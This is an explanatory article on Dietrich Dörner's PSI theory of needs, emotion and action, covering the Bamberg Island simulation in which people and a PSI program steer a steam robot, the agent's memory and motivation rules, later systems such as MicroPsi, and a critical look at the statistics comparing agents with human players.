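# Dietrich Dörner's "Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens" and the PSI Agents on the Island

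## The book and the island its agents live on

*Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens* (2002) is a book by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner about how needs, emotions and thinking together control what a person does. Its theory is called PSI, after the Greek letter Ψ, and is unrelated to parapsychology. Dörner's group at the University of Bamberg turned part of the theory into a computer program that steers a steam-driven robot around a simulated island, where the robot must find fuel and water to keep running. The group also had people steer the same robot around the same island, to compare their behaviour with the program's.

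Dörner, born in Berlin in 1938, directed Bamberg's Institute of Theoretical Psychology for many years and retired in 2006. Readers outside psychology mostly know him for *Die Logik des Mißlingens* (in English, *The Logic of Failure*), a popular book on how people go wrong in complex situations. He had already asked in a report for 1982/83 whether the natural human "thinking apparatus" can cope with complex, quickly changing surroundings where much of what is going on is hidden. He admired human long-term memory but thought people could take in very little new information at a time.

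PSI theory starts from needs. In *Das Leben von Ψ* (2001), Dörner, Schaub and Detje define a need as the signal that some quantity, such as the water in a tank, has departed from its set value. Some needs are material, like those for water and fuel. Others concern information, such as the needs for certainty about what will happen and for competence, the ability to get things done. Needs compete for control of behaviour, and the winning need directs the search for a goal that would satisfy it. The state of the needs also changes how the whole system works, for instance how precisely it perceives and how easily a second need can interrupt the first. The theory treats emotions as such changes in how the system perceives, thinks and acts, so it has no separate emotion module.

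### The book and its predecessor

The Bern publisher Huber published the book in a psychology research series, with the subtitle *eine neuronale Theorie der Handlungsregulation* ("a neural theory of action regulation"). Sources disagree about who wrote it. The University of Bamberg's publication record lists Dörner alone. Other citations add his Bamberg colleagues Christina Bartl, Frank Detje, Jürgen Gerdes, Dorothée Halcour and Harald Schaub, and some also include Ulrike Starker.

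The word "neural" in the subtitle refers to the theory's building material. In the version that Dörner and colleagues published in 2001, everything the agent stores and every process that works on its memory consists of simplified model neurons. These combine in the same format whether they represent how a tree looks or a sequence of actions. Dörner and colleagues also treat the familiar kinds of memory, such as short-term and long-term, as passing phases of a single system rather than as separate stores.

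"Seelenwagen" means the carriage or chariot of the soul, and the term is far older than PSI. One essay in *Vom Seelengefährt zum Glorienleib* (Bergemann, Roling and Bohle, 2018) covers the early history of the idea between Plato and the Neoplatonists, late ancient philosophers who believed the soul had a vehicle of fine matter. We can only guess whether Dörner had them in mind, but a steam engine on wheels could be seen as a modern version of that vehicle.

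Three years earlier, Rowohlt, a general publisher, had released Dörner's 832-page *Bauplan für eine Seele* (1999), or "Blueprint for a soul". Its thesis, according to the publisher's description, is that people can give a machine a soul, but first they have to know what a soul is and what it consists of. The Bamberg papers on the island cite *Bauplan* as the statement of PSI theory, so the 2002 book restates and develops a theory already in print.

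### Explaining a mind by building one

Dörner's method is often called synthetic psychology. The researcher writes down hypotheses about how a mind works, builds a system that follows them, and watches what it does. Experimental psychology usually starts with observed behaviour and works back to the factors that influence it.

In *Theoretische Psychologie?*, a much later course text, Dörner explained why he found the usual approach insufficient. Physicists collect facts to build theories about things nobody can see. Rutherford and Bohr, for example, took some odd patterns of scattered rays and proposed that the atom resembles a tiny solar system. Psychologists, he complained, had stopped at the facts. He also objected to averages. No two of 30 people given the same complex problem will behave in exactly the same way, yet the standard analysis reduces their behaviour to a mean and a variance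 and treats the rest as error. Dörner called statistics the greatest imaginable machine for destroying data. This is polemical and ignores what averages are good for, but it explains why the Bamberg group later tried to reproduce the behaviour of single players as well as the scores of groups.

Another reason for building whole agents is that mental processes are hard to separate. Dörner and colleagues give the example of someone stuck on a problem, who gets annoyed at not finding the solution, feels proud of a promising idea, then feels helpless when it fails. If the problem looks unsolvable, the person may give up on it and just try not to look foolish, so the motive changes partway through the task. The cognitive scientist Allen Newell had called for a unified theory of cognition. The Bamberg group argues that cognition alone is not enough, because a theory of thinking that leaves out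 feelings and motives cannot describe even this ordinary episode.

Writing such a theory as a program imposes some discipline. *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, by Dörner, Levi and colleagues, lists the uses of a model, including making hypotheses explicit, checking that they are consistent and showing what follows when they operate together. To program a claim about anxiety, for example, someone has to decide which number goes up and by how much, whereas a textbook can leave the claim vague for decades.

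The robot is a steam engine with a boiler and a burner, so it needs water and fuel, and it uses both up in looking for more. Dörner and colleagues chose a machine that nobody would normally call alive to show that their principles hold for any living thing. They appeal to Aristotle, for whom the soul is the principle that gives a body's striving its form, and conclude that the agent has a soul in that sense. They note that a refrigerator also strives for a certain state, but decline to discuss whether it has a soul. A reader can reject all of this and still find the program useful. A more serious limitation is that a running program shows only that its hypotheses are complete enough to produce behaviour. Other hypotheses might produce the same behaviour, and people might work differently. To learn anything about people, the group needed a task that both people and the program could do.

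### Why the group wrote its own world

The group had used two worlds before, "Garten" ("Garden") and "BioLab", each serving as an environment for PSI and a task for human participants. The Island came out of a project, funded by the German Research Foundation, to explain and predict how people act on their own in complex environments. In *„Insel“*, the documentation of the program, Detje explains why the alternatives were unsuitable. Robotics simulators reproduced physical detail that the group did not need and took a long time to change. Simulations of large-scale social phenomena had too few concrete objects for a single agent to handle. Problem-solving tasks from cognitive science gave the player a single goal, whereas the group wanted recurring needs. Commercial games either allowed too narrow a range of behaviour or had graphics too rich for the program's simple perception, and they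 did not record the player's actions.

For every game, the Island program writes separate files for the course of play, the player's behaviour, mouse movements and changes in each need, plus an overview of the results. All of the world's places, paths and objects are stored in plain text files, so researchers can change them in an ordinary text editor. The PSI program reads files in the same format before it starts, which is the main reason to say that people and the program faced the same task.

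For the first studies, the group built an island of 45 places and 150 connections. Each place is a scene with objects in it, such as dunes, rocks, bushes or a puddle. From each place the robot can try to leave in eight compass directions, though thickets or boulders block many of them. The robot must approach an object before acting on it, and must back away before turning to another object or leaving. Once close, it can do five things to the object: take, sieve, suck, hammer or shake it. Parts of the island resemble a maze, and a player can go round in circles.

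### What players read and what they earned

Players first read a story in which scientists have discovered "nucleotides", an ideal nuclear reactor fuel that gives off heat without harmful radiation and dissolves completely in water. (It is unrelated to real nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA.) Nobody can manufacture the fuel, but a small volcano on the South Sea island of Nucleotidios keeps ejecting it. Because of the ash, sulphur fumes and flying lava, the player stays on a ship at anchor and steers a robot called James.

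James runs on steam. He presses oil out of plants to heat his boiler and pumps up fresh water, but he cannot use sea water. Bad roads and fumes damage him, and he can repair himself if he finds plants with the right ingredients for a rinsing fluid. The instructions don't specify which plants those are or where the water is, so players have to find out. Players were also instructed to think aloud so that the researchers could follow their decisions.

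The task was to collect as many nucleotides as possible while keeping James in working order. According to Detje, players began with five nucleotides as samples and received 20 pfennigs at the end for each one they held. If James broke down from lack of water or fuel, or from too much damage, the player lost five nucleotides and got a new robot. A breakdown therefore cost one Deutsche Mark, and the player had to wait for the replacement. The sums were small, but the exchange rate gave players a way to weigh a risky trip against the nucleotides it might bring. In the documented settings, a game ends after 60 minutes.

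Detje describes the conditions as identical for people and for the program. This is fair as a description of the island's rules, but people and the program differed a good deal in what they could see and what they knew beforehand.

A person sees a picture of the current place through James's camera, with buttons for the directions and the tools. Gauges show hunger, thirst, damage, the time and the number of nucleotides, and in the standard version a sound goes off when a need becomes pressing. Neither the person nor the program gets a map; the one on the screen during a PSI run is for the researcher watching. The program also receives only the current place, but it works from black-and-white information alone. According to Dörner and colleagues, the agent combines elementary patterns of dots into objects, compares these with what it has stored, and recognises a place by the arrangement of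 its objects.

A person also arrives knowing that people eat hazelnuts and that puddles contain water, and has read that oily plants will fuel the burner. The program has to learn by trying which places offer food or drink. It also can't be paid in pfennigs, and the Island's files record a nucleotide in the same notation as a meal, as a reduction of 0.4 in a quantity called "Nukleo".

### A worked example from the files

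Readers can follow the game's arithmetic in the files that Detje reproduces. Each need is rated from 0 to 1, and a higher number means a more urgent need. The table gives some of the documented effects.

| Object | What the player must do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hazelnuts | take | hunger falls by 0.3 |
| Sunflower | take | hunger falls by 0.4 |
| Puddle | suck | thirst falls by 0.5 |
| Reeds | suck | thirst falls by 0.4 |
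| Repair plant (listed as "Pfef") | take | damage falls by 0.4 |
| One kind of flower | take | damage rises by 0.2 |
| One kind of dune | sieve, then take | a nucleotide |
| One kind of rock | hammer, then take | a nucleotide |

A second kind of flower has no effect on James, and a second kind of dune contains nothing, however often the player sieves it. Norddünen ("north dunes") has six dunes, three of each kind, and a fish that also yields a nucleotide.

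Suppose James is standing at Norddünen and approaches one of the good dunes. The player has to sieve the dune, which changes it into a new object, before James can take the nucleotide. Judging by the labels in the settings file, every manipulation also adds 0.02 to hunger and 0.03 to thirst. Sieving and taking would then add 0.04 to hunger and 0.06 to thirst for a nucleotide worth 20 pfennigs, and one visit to a puddle would offset the thirst from eight such finds. The passage of time depletes him more than these actions do. If the growth rates in the same file apply once a second, as its clock setting suggests, James's full water tank would empty in a little over seven minutes even if he did nothing.

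Now James leaves for Nordkap ("north cape"), to the north-east. The file gives this path a quality of 0.8 and a rockfall on every fifth crossing. The program adds 1 minus the quality to James's damage, so each crossing adds 0.2, and a rockfall adds another 0.07. Five crossings, including one rockfall, add 1.07. Without repairs, that takes an undamaged robot past the top of the scale, and it would need three helpings of the repair plant to repair the damage. The road surface causes nearly all of the damage, though a player is more likely to notice and remember the rocks.

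Two other paths out of Norddünen, east to Haselwald ("hazel wood") and south-east to the steppe, have a perfect surface and no rockfall. The player's screen doesn't mark them as safe, and the program gets no hint either, so player and program both have to try paths and remember where they took damage.

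## How a PSI agent chooses what to do

Suppose a PSI agent is at Norddünen and its water is running low. It has drunk before, at a place with a puddle, a tree and some tufts of grass, but it remembers the place only vaguely and barely remembers the way there. It has to choose one need to act on, find a way to meet it and deal with whatever goes wrong.

### How a need takes control

In *Das Leben von Ψ*, Dörner and colleagues describe each need as a tank that should stay filled to a set mark. While the level is below the mark, a sensor keeps sending signals to a unit called a motivator, which adds them up. The motivator's activity is the logarithm of the sum, so it grows quickly at first and then slows. Each doubling of the sum adds the same amount, so going from 10 signals to 20 raises the activity as much as going from 100 to 200. This keeps the strength of a long-neglected need within bounds.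 Elsewhere in the paper, need strength is proportional to the shortfall and accumulation over time is optional, so the logarithm may be more a programming choice than a claim about people.

Several motivators are usually active, but only one can control the agent's behavior at a time. The program multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of satisfying it, then selects the motivator with the largest product. Suppose an agent's thirst is 0.6 and its hunger is 0.4. It is unsure where to find water, so its expectation of success is 0.5 and the product is 0.30. It knows of a hazel bush nearby, so its expectation of finding food is 0.9 and the product is 0.36. The agent goes for food, although it is thirstier than it is hungry.

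As time passes, thirst rises to 0.8 and its product to 0.40. An agent following this rule alone would turn round at once, and might turn back a moment later. Künzel (2004), in *PSI lernt sprechen*, a Bamberg doctoral thesis, explains that the motive in control gets a bonus to prevent this switching back and forth. With a bonus of 0.05 (also invented), hunger totals 0.41 and stays in control until thirst reaches 0.9 and its product 0.45. The other needs still count as side goals. An agent looking for food can stop to drink at a puddle it passes, unless its hunger has become too strong.

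### Remembering, planning and trying

Thirst now controls the agent's behavior. According to Künzel, the agent first checks whether anything at its present place would satisfy the need, or whether it could turn some object into something that would. The dunes and the fish there can't do either, so it searches its memory for a complete route to water. It recalls past situations that resemble the present one and follows the record of what happened next to see whether it leads to water.

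Dörner and colleagues illustrate what follows with an imaginary monologue. The agent at Norddünen recalls that north, north-east and then south-west should bring it to Haselwald, where it can drink. It tries north, which doesn't work. Next it tries to plan, which means building a new route out of single steps. It picks an action it believes possible, works out where that would lead and continues from there. If the chain breaks off, it goes back to an earlier step and tries another branch. East would lead to a stretch of steppe with nothing useful beyond it. South should lead to a wood, and west from there to an ancient tomb with water, but south fails too. The last resort is trial and error, in which the agent prefers actions it has not yet used at that place. North-east does nothing, west brings it to the coast, and planning starts again. (In the files that Detje documents, Haselwald lies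 directly east of Norddünen, so either the authors had another layout in mind or this agent remembers the island badly.)

The program does all of this searching with one simple process. It sends activation from the current situation through the network and lists the actions it reaches. It sends a second wave from the goal and lists the linking neurons it reaches. Then it activates both lists together, and any neuron where the activation overlaps points to an action that leads to the goal. If there is no overlap, the agent knows of no single action that would reach the goal.

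The search can fail because the agent never learned a route or has forgotten it. The agent may also stop looking too early, because every failure lowers its competence level. Many cognitive psychologists would call this process thinking, but Dörner and colleagues hesitate to do so because their agent cannot examine and change its own strategies. They regard that ability as the core of human thinking.

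### A memory that decays

The agent's memory is a continuous record of what it perceived and did. Whenever the scene or the action changes, the program adds an entry and links it to the one before. Most of these links fade quickly. But when a need arises or the agent satisfies one, the program strengthens the entries just before that event. It also strengthens a link each time the agent uses it. Only isolated stretches of the record survive, such as the last few steps before a drink. These become the agent's knowledge of places and its routines for action.

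Dörner and colleagues give exact rules for this. Let *s* be the strength of a link, between 0 and 1, *V* a constant for strengthening and *Z* a constant for decay:

- When the program strengthens a link, s := (√s + V)².
- In each unit of time, the link decays, so that s := √(s² − Z).

With V = 0.02, a link of 0.05 rises to 0.059, a gain of 0.009, while a link of 0.15 rises to about 0.166, a gain of 0.016. Decay, by contrast, affects weaker links more. With Z = 0.02, a link of 0.9 falls only to 0.889, but a link of 0.2 falls to 0.141 and reaches zero after one more unit of time. The link of 0.9 would last about 40 units without use.

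Together, the two rules strongly favour links that are already strong. With both constants at 0.02, a link that the agent uses once per time unit grows if it starts above roughly 0.4 and weakens if it starts below. A link of 0.05 would disappear within one unit, even with strengthening. The figures therefore illustrate the form of the rules and can hardly be the settings of a working agent.

Forgetting is useful in the theory. As links drop out, a stored scene loses detail, and Dörner and colleagues compare the result to moth-eaten cloth. A memory of one particular puddle with grass on the left and a tree behind it may shrink to a puddle with something green nearby. More places now match the memory, so the agent can apply what it learned at one puddle to another. For the same reason, it can mistake a useless place for a good one, or make a plan with a step that doesn't exist. Forgetting also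 leads the agent to re-explore places it has not visited for a long time. Künzel notes, however, that the version of the program in the 2004 thesis did not yet fully implement forgetting, so some PSI agents may not have had a memory like this.

### Certainty and competence

Our agent has now expected three things that did not happen. Its certainty falls each time, and also when it doesn't know what to do or where to go. A correct prediction raises certainty even if the event is unpleasant. Dörner and colleagues give the example of someone who sees storm clouds, expects to get soaked, and does.

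Competence rises when the agent satisfies a need, and Dörner and colleagues specify that it rises more the more urgent the need was. It also rises when an action has any effect at all, even smashing something. It drops when an action fails and gradually declines while a need stays unmet. Competence can be low even when certainty is high, as when someone sees a disaster coming but can do nothing about it.

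Both levels overshoot when they change, then settle. If certainty is 0.9 and the agent meets a surprise of strength 0.1, certainty first drops by twice that amount, to 0.7, and then recovers to 0.8. In effect, the program reacts to the speed of the change as well as to the new level. The dip raises arousal sharply, and the agent usually stops what it is doing and looks around, which an observer would describe as a fright.

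Arousal grows with the number and strength of active needs. Low certainty and low competence count as needs, so they add to it. High arousal raises the selection threshold, so the agent sticks to its present aim and misses both opportunities and dangers. It also lowers the resolution level, so the agent compares things faster but less precisely. The agent then confuses similar objects, makes short, crude plans and expects too much of them. As a result, it can end up under falling rocks at a place it had learned to avoid.

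Low certainty also makes the agent interrupt itself more often to check its surroundings, and in extreme cases it does little else.

Some of these influences conflict. According to Dörner and colleagues, an agent with low competence hesitates and plans for longer because it doesn't trust its abilities. But low competence also raises arousal, which lowers the resolution level and makes plans shorter and riskier. Low competence can also make an agent seek adventure or hide somewhere familiar, depending on how low it is. The program has to settle such conflicts with particular numbers. The verbal version of the theory, though, could fit either outcome, which makes it easy to reconcile with behaviour afterwards and hard to disprove.

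### Anger, flight or curiosity

Now put an unexpected obstacle between the agent and the water. Certainty falls and arousal rises. If the obstacle is hard to remove, competence falls as well and arousal rises further. What the agent does next depends on how much competence it has left:

- With very high competence, arousal stays moderate and the agent calmly explores the obstacle.
- With middling competence, it attacks. Hitting the obstacle might have some effect, which would restore competence, and might also reveal what the thing is. But the resolution level is low, so the attack is rather blind and may achieve nothing.
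- With low competence, it flees, or approaches very hesitantly and mostly watches.

On this view, anger is only a name for the middle case. Künzel applies the same idea to people who have locked themselves out of a room. Someone who feels capable shrugs and fetches the caretaker. Someone less confident rattles and kicks the door, which doesn't open it but does make it shake. Someone whose competence was already very low bursts into tears, and may regain some competence by cursing whoever designed the door.

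The door example is familiar and shows how one variable could connect reactions that seem different, but it doesn't establish that competence is the variable that matters in people. Someone may kick a door because they are late, or because nobody is watching. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure or manipulate a person's sense of competence before the door closes.

### Exploration, routine and boredom

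*Das Leben von Ψ* also describes what happened when Dörner and colleagues released an agent into a new world, much simpler than the Island. Each situation in this world was a row of six binary digits, and each action was a letter that could change some of them.

At first the agent knew nothing and could only try actions. It found that action A turned 000 000 into 000 010, that B did nothing there, and that some situations hurt. Its competence and certainty dropped, its arousal rose, and by about the hundredth time step it had almost died of thirst.

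Later the agent had enough memories to plan. In one episode it was thirsty at 111 010 and wanted to reach 101 000. It dropped one line of planning that led to 111 000, which was painful. It then settled on the sequence E, F, M because this would bring it to 101 110, which at least resembled the goal. It saw that G and F would complete the route from there.

In the third phase, the agent had a fixed sequence of 6 actions for food and another of 11 for water, and it shuttled between the two places, avoiding all the painful ones. But because it now met each need early, each satisfaction was small and added little to competence, which slowly sank. With certainty high and competence low, the agent left its usual path to try other actions and soon got hurt. Dörner and colleagues point out that such exploration helps if a water source dries up, because the agent may by then know of another.

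They call these phases very human and treat plausibility as a first test of the theory. They admit that the test is soft, but report that early versions of their agent failed it pitifully. A programmer who sees an agent starve beside a food source, or carry on as before after a disaster, learns that something is missing.

Still, some phases are stronger evidence than others. Nearly any program that starts without knowledge, learns from its results and reuses what worked will move from exploring to routine. The renewed exploration is more distinctive, because the agent gave up a routine that met all its bodily needs. But it follows directly from the rule that small satisfactions bring little competence, so it is not evidence that people follow that rule. Dörner and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the program reproduces behaviour that people have already shown, and consider detailed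 prediction of new behaviour the best test.

### Does the agent feel helpless?

During these runs the agent commented on its situation, at one point saying that everything was too hard for it. Dörner and colleagues had written the sentences in advance, and the program selected one according to the agent's internal state. They call the sentences signs, not real language. But they insist that nobody added the expressions of helplessness to make the agent seem human, and that it really does feel helpless.

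Part of this claim holds up. The sentence depends on the competence level, and a low level has consequences, such as making the agent give up a search sooner. A toy that complained at random would have no such state behind its complaints. But if the group had attached the sentence "I am being careful" to the same low level, the agent would have behaved the same way, as far as their description goes, and observers would have credited it with prudence. We can't tell from the behaviour alone which label is right. The same caution applies to the agent's cartoon face, because the group specified which facial muscles go with which internal state.

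So the runs support the claim that the agent has a state that does some of what helplessness does in people. They give no evidence that the agent experiences anything in that state, and the group's own account of what the agent lacks weakens the case that it does. They say it is incapable of grief, pride, jealousy or love because it cannot turn its attention to itself. It can get into something like depression, but to grieve it would have to look back over its life and grasp that something valuable will never return. Human helplessness often involves self-reflection too. The group thought they knew how to add this ability, but this version did not have it.

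### An agent that asks questions

In a thesis, Künzel gave the agent a limited ability to learn and use words. The language program, PSI-Lingua, builds on the model neurons from the book's theory. In their basic form, these neurons have four kinds of connection, which lead forward along a sequence, back along it, up to the whole, and down to the parts. Künzel added two more kinds solely for language.

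Künzel reports that PSI-Lingua can learn names for objects, situations, needs, movements and actions, and can ask and answer questions about its world and its needs. An agent that doesn't know what to do with an object can therefore ask a person instead of trying everything. Questions also serve the agent's social need for signals that it is accepted. It receives such a signal when somebody asks it something or answers it, and a negative one when nobody answers its own question.

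To study how people would treat such an agent, Künzel had them explore a simulated sewer system of 64 places with it, repairing canals and collecting gold. The agent needed electricity, water and repairs, and like James it had to find out what objects were good for. Burning a newspaper, for example, left ash that contained a gold piece. The same people also explored with a virtual robot that depended on them entirely. Künzel's case studies include one participant who found the agent an obstacle, another who found it a help and a relief, and one who saw it as a personality. These reactions are evidence of people's attitudes to the agent, but they can't establish that its needs work like human ones, since people also attribute minds to much simpler programs.

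### MicroPsi and other descendants

MicroPsi, by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, is the best-known reimplementation of the theory. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) traces it to Dörner's work of 1999 and 2002, the years of *Bauplan für eine Seele* and *Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens*, and dates the first version to 2003–2007. MicroPsi agents also have bodily and cognitive urges, and their situation and performance affect how they think. According to the MicroPsi Project's *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness*, a single kind of network represents their plans, perceptions and actions, and researchers can build quite different agents on the same framework.

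Bach and his collaborators thought highly of the theory. They considered PSI unusual among models of the whole mind because Dörner's group had compared its account of emotion with people solving complex problems. But they criticized the Bamberg software as unsuitable for independent experiments and unable to scale up to the theory's full account of how the mind represents the world. Dörner and colleagues did offer PSI and the Island for download, so access alone can't have been the difficulty. The criticism matters because a result is weaker evidence if only its authors can readily reproduce or vary it. It did not end the cooperation between the groups. The MicroPsi Project's *Publications regarding the project* includes a symposium contribution by Bach, Dörner and others in 2005 and a joint tutorial in 2006.

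Dörner restated the theory in English with the psychologist Dominik Güss in *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013), which sets out five basic human needs, relates the model neurons to specific brain areas and describes thinking as scanning a neural network. In a later commentary, *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition* (Güss and Dörner, 2017), they argue that the interaction of motivation, emotion and cognition distinguishes human intelligence from artificial intelligence. This seems inconsistent with the PSI program, in which all three interact, unless they meant only the kinds of AI then in common use.

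Other programmers have kept the needs and replaced much of the rest. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, placed two groups of PSI-based agents on a map with scattered food. Their agents have leaky need tanks and memories that fade, but choose among action plans that the researchers wrote. The agents helped members of their own group and were hostile to the other, and a built-in bias against outsiders made each group more cohesive. The researchers also programmed an initial dislike of the other group and a reward for helping, so the hostility is less surprising than the occasional friendships between members of different groups.

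A separate line of work began with *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013), which formalised part of Dörner's theory for characters in video games. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose to adapt it to conversational agents, including a companion and a research assistant. They drop water and fuel from the list of needs but keep competence and the reduction of uncertainty, alongside needs such as affiliation and nurturing. The agent would try to keep each need within an acceptable range, not maximise any of them. An urgent need would push it towards a fast response, and otherwise it would weigh its goals more carefully.

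Mikeda and Goertzel keep arousal, resolution level and the selection threshold in this design, renaming the last "focus", but they connect them differently. In Dörner's agent, resolution falls as arousal rises, whereas here it depends on the difference between the overall strength of the needs and their urgency, so an agent with strong needs and plenty of time would think in detail. They also separate feelings, which summarise the agent's state before it acts, from emotions, which evaluate the outcome afterwards.

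## Groups of agents compared with groups of people

The Bamberg group's simplest test of PSI was to give people and agents the same task and compare their averages. The group wanted to know whether the program does about as well as people and whether it behaves like them during the task. These are separate questions because two players can get the same score by playing very differently.

### BioLab

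The first of these comparisons used BioLab, one of the games that preceded the Island. In *Comparing the behaviour of PSI with human behaviour in the BioLab game*, Bartl and Dörner (1998) compared 19 people with 19 runs of the program. Elkady's Bamberg dissertation, *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities* (2006), describes the design. Players ran a plant that made electricity and heat from sugar-beet molasses, which they altered with ten catalysts. They had to produce both kinds of energy and avoid contamination, and nobody told them how the plant worked. Some catalysts always had an effect, while others worked only under particular conditions. Solutions that had met a need stopped working after several uses.

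People played for an hour. Bartl and Dörner varied the agents' settings, mainly memory capacity and depth of planning, at random within a certain range. They cut off each agent's record at the average number of actions people had taken. The random settings left little room for tuning individual agents to the human results, and the cutoff kept agents from getting ahead just by acting more often.

People and agents did not differ significantly in their scores, and a similar share of their actions had an effect. Bartl and Dörner called the two kinds of behaviour remarkably parallel. However, no agent did as well as the most successful people. Bartl and Dörner attributed this to people changing how they think and plan as they go, which PSI could not do because it lacked language and self-reflection. That may be right, but the best players could also have had better memories or made luckier early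 guesses, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The first comparison on the Island

In *PSI plays "island"* (1999), Detje compared 29 people who played on the Island for one hour with 19 agent runs of 300 program cycles. On average, the people visited 31.07 of the 45 places and the agents 29.37. The people approached an average of 161.24 objects and the agents 150.00. The printed averages for nucleotides, of which the island has 80, are 39.00 for people and 41.76 for agents.

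The labels on the nucleotide figures are probably swapped. Players collect whole nucleotides, so 19 agents cannot average 41.76, since a total of 793 gives 41.74 and 794 gives 41.79. But a total of 1,211 among 29 people does give 41.76. The people therefore probably averaged 41.76 and the agents 39.00, which would also fit Detje's later results. The gap is under three nucleotides either way. The correction matters more for the spread of the scores, since it would mean that people varied much more than agents, with a standard deviation of 17.70 against 9.98.

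Detje concluded that PSI could already handle the Island as successfully as people, but differently. The agents changed places much more often and manipulated objects much less. Detje wrote that people prefer to explore what they already see, while PSI prefers to look for what it has not yet seen. The paper gives no figures for this difference, although it is the most interesting result. It also gives no reason for equating 300 cycles with an hour of human play. The agents could have found more nucleotides in a longer run, so the close match in scores depends partly on when the runs stopped.

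### Thirty agents and a mixed group of people

Detje's documentation of the Island includes a later, more detailed comparison. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets, and the t-test results as printed. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the variation within the groups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

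| Measure | People | Agents | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 31.84 (6.63) | 33.23 (4.35) | −1.025 | 0.308 |
| Nucleotides collected | 42.70 (17.13) | 38.00 (5.25) | 1.459 | 0.149 |
| Robots used | 7.70 (1.66) | 6.70 (0.99) | 2.997 | 0.004 |
| Changes of place | 111.18 (27.54) | 126.43 (30.41) | −2.306 | 0.240 |
| Objects approached | 161.04 (27.97) | 161.03 (13.43) | 0.001 | 0.999 |
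| Object manipulations | 245.82 (57.04) | 203.37 (15.76) | 7.415 | 0.000 |

Detje found these results very satisfactory because four of the six measures showed no significant difference. The correct number is almost certainly three, because the t of −2.306 for changes of place implies a p of about 0.024, and the printed p seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The printed t for manipulations is also too high, since the printed averages give a t of about 4, but the difference is significant either way.

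The group sizes are uncertain too. The table's caption gives 30 for each, but the human averages equal those of five groups of ten reported elsewhere in the documentation, and most of the printed t-values fit 50 people and 30 agents. Even with 30 people, the difference in the fourth measure, changes of place, would be just significant, with a t of about 2.04.

If the figure of 50 is right, the human sample combined five groups that played under different conditions. Ten people played the ordinary game. In two other groups, the experimenters regularly gave players nucleotides or took them away to try to influence their emotions. Players in the fourth group answered questions about their own approach, and those in the fifth described what they were seeing and doing. Detje reports that the emotional manipulation did not produce the expected differences in behaviour, so including those two groups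 probably did little harm. But the players who described their actions made an average of 109 unsuccessful manipulations, compared with 44 in the ordinary game.

The agents look more human when compared only with the ten ordinary players. Those players manipulated objects 216 times and used 6.9 robots on average, against 203 and 6.7 for the agents. Nine other players, whom the experimenters asked to think aloud, were even closer on some measures, with 200 manipulations and 37.6 nucleotides against the agents' 203 and 38.0. These groups are far too small to establish a match, and it is easy to find a flattering comparison after seeing the results. Still, the two differences Detje reported as significant depend heavily on which people the agents are compared with.

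### What "no significant difference" can show

A t-test can fail to find a difference because the groups are alike or because they have too few members. With 50 people and 30 agents, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In the later comparison, 0.65 standard deviations is about nine nucleotides, or a fifth of what people collected. For the same 80% chance, the difference would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations with 30 in each group, and about 0.93 with BioLab's 19 in each.

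To show that two groups are alike, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would be unimportant, then show that the data rule out a larger one. On the Island, a natural limit would have been five nucleotides, the penalty for losing a robot. The usual procedure checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the limit. For nucleotides, the interval runs from people collecting about one fewer than the agents to about ten more, so the data don't establish equivalence.

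The same calculation supports the program on two other measures. The average number of objects approached could plausibly differ between agents and people by at most about nine out of 161, and the average number of places visited by at most about four. This is positive evidence that the averages were close. Requiring agents and people to be exactly equal would also be unreasonable, since with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

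People's scores also varied much more than the agents' scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people collected between 26 and 60 nucleotides, and two-thirds of the agents between 33 and 43. The mixture of conditions explains little of this, because differences between the five human groups account for only about 6% of the variance in people's scores. If all the agents had the same settings, one would expect their scores to vary little, but a group of agents that all play like an average person does not reproduce the variation among people.

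The Bamberg group had a practical reason to want its agents to match people, since it planned to study how societies of agents form and break up. Detje argued that this made sense only once single agents had proved sufficiently "human". Rough agreement in performance may be enough for that purpose.

Each agent had to discover where to find water and what to do with a dune while keeping itself supplied and out of danger. The agents did about as well as people, who already knew what things like puddles were. This is evidence that the parts of the theory work together, and it is a better argument for the theory than one that depends on significance tests. But the rules give every player the same tanks, paths and hiding places, so competent players that work quite differently might end up with similar totals. None of these comparisons tested a rival program, built on other principles, against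 the same people.

### Eight measures and one correlation

Elkady and Ulrike Starker, another member of the Bamberg group, gave their agents more variety. In *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (2004), Dörner and Starker report a comparison of 20 people with 20 agents that had different "personalities", meaning different values for settings such as how steeply arousal rises when a need grows. The people played for two hours and the agents for what Dörner and Starker call an equivalent period.

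Dörner and Starker report a canonical correlation of .88 between agents and people across eight measures. They describe this as highly significant and similar to earlier results, for which they cite *Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens*. The .88 comes from the later experiment, and they give no figure from the book.

Elkady's dissertation appears to contain the averages behind it. The 20 people, mostly students, played on a larger version of the island where resources renewed themselves. The middle column below shows 20 agents, each with its own settings. The last column shows 20 runs that all used the same settings, which Elkady chose to imitate four players who mainly aimed to keep the robot safe.

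| Average per game | People | Agents with 20 different settings | "Survival" agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 266.85 | 327.00 | 602.85 |
| Failed moves | 351.05 | 297.45 | 482.75 |
| Places visited | 64.45 | 70.25 | 74.00 |
| Breakdowns | 4.45 | 2.85 | 4.85 |
| Objects approached | 292.40 | 257.70 | 325.00 |
| Successful manipulations | 319.15 | 213.35 | 249.95 |
| Failed manipulations | 277.45 | 240.65 | 290.65 |
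| Nucleotides found | 81.95 | 81.15 | 63.80 |
| Canonical correlation with people | | .88 | .89 |

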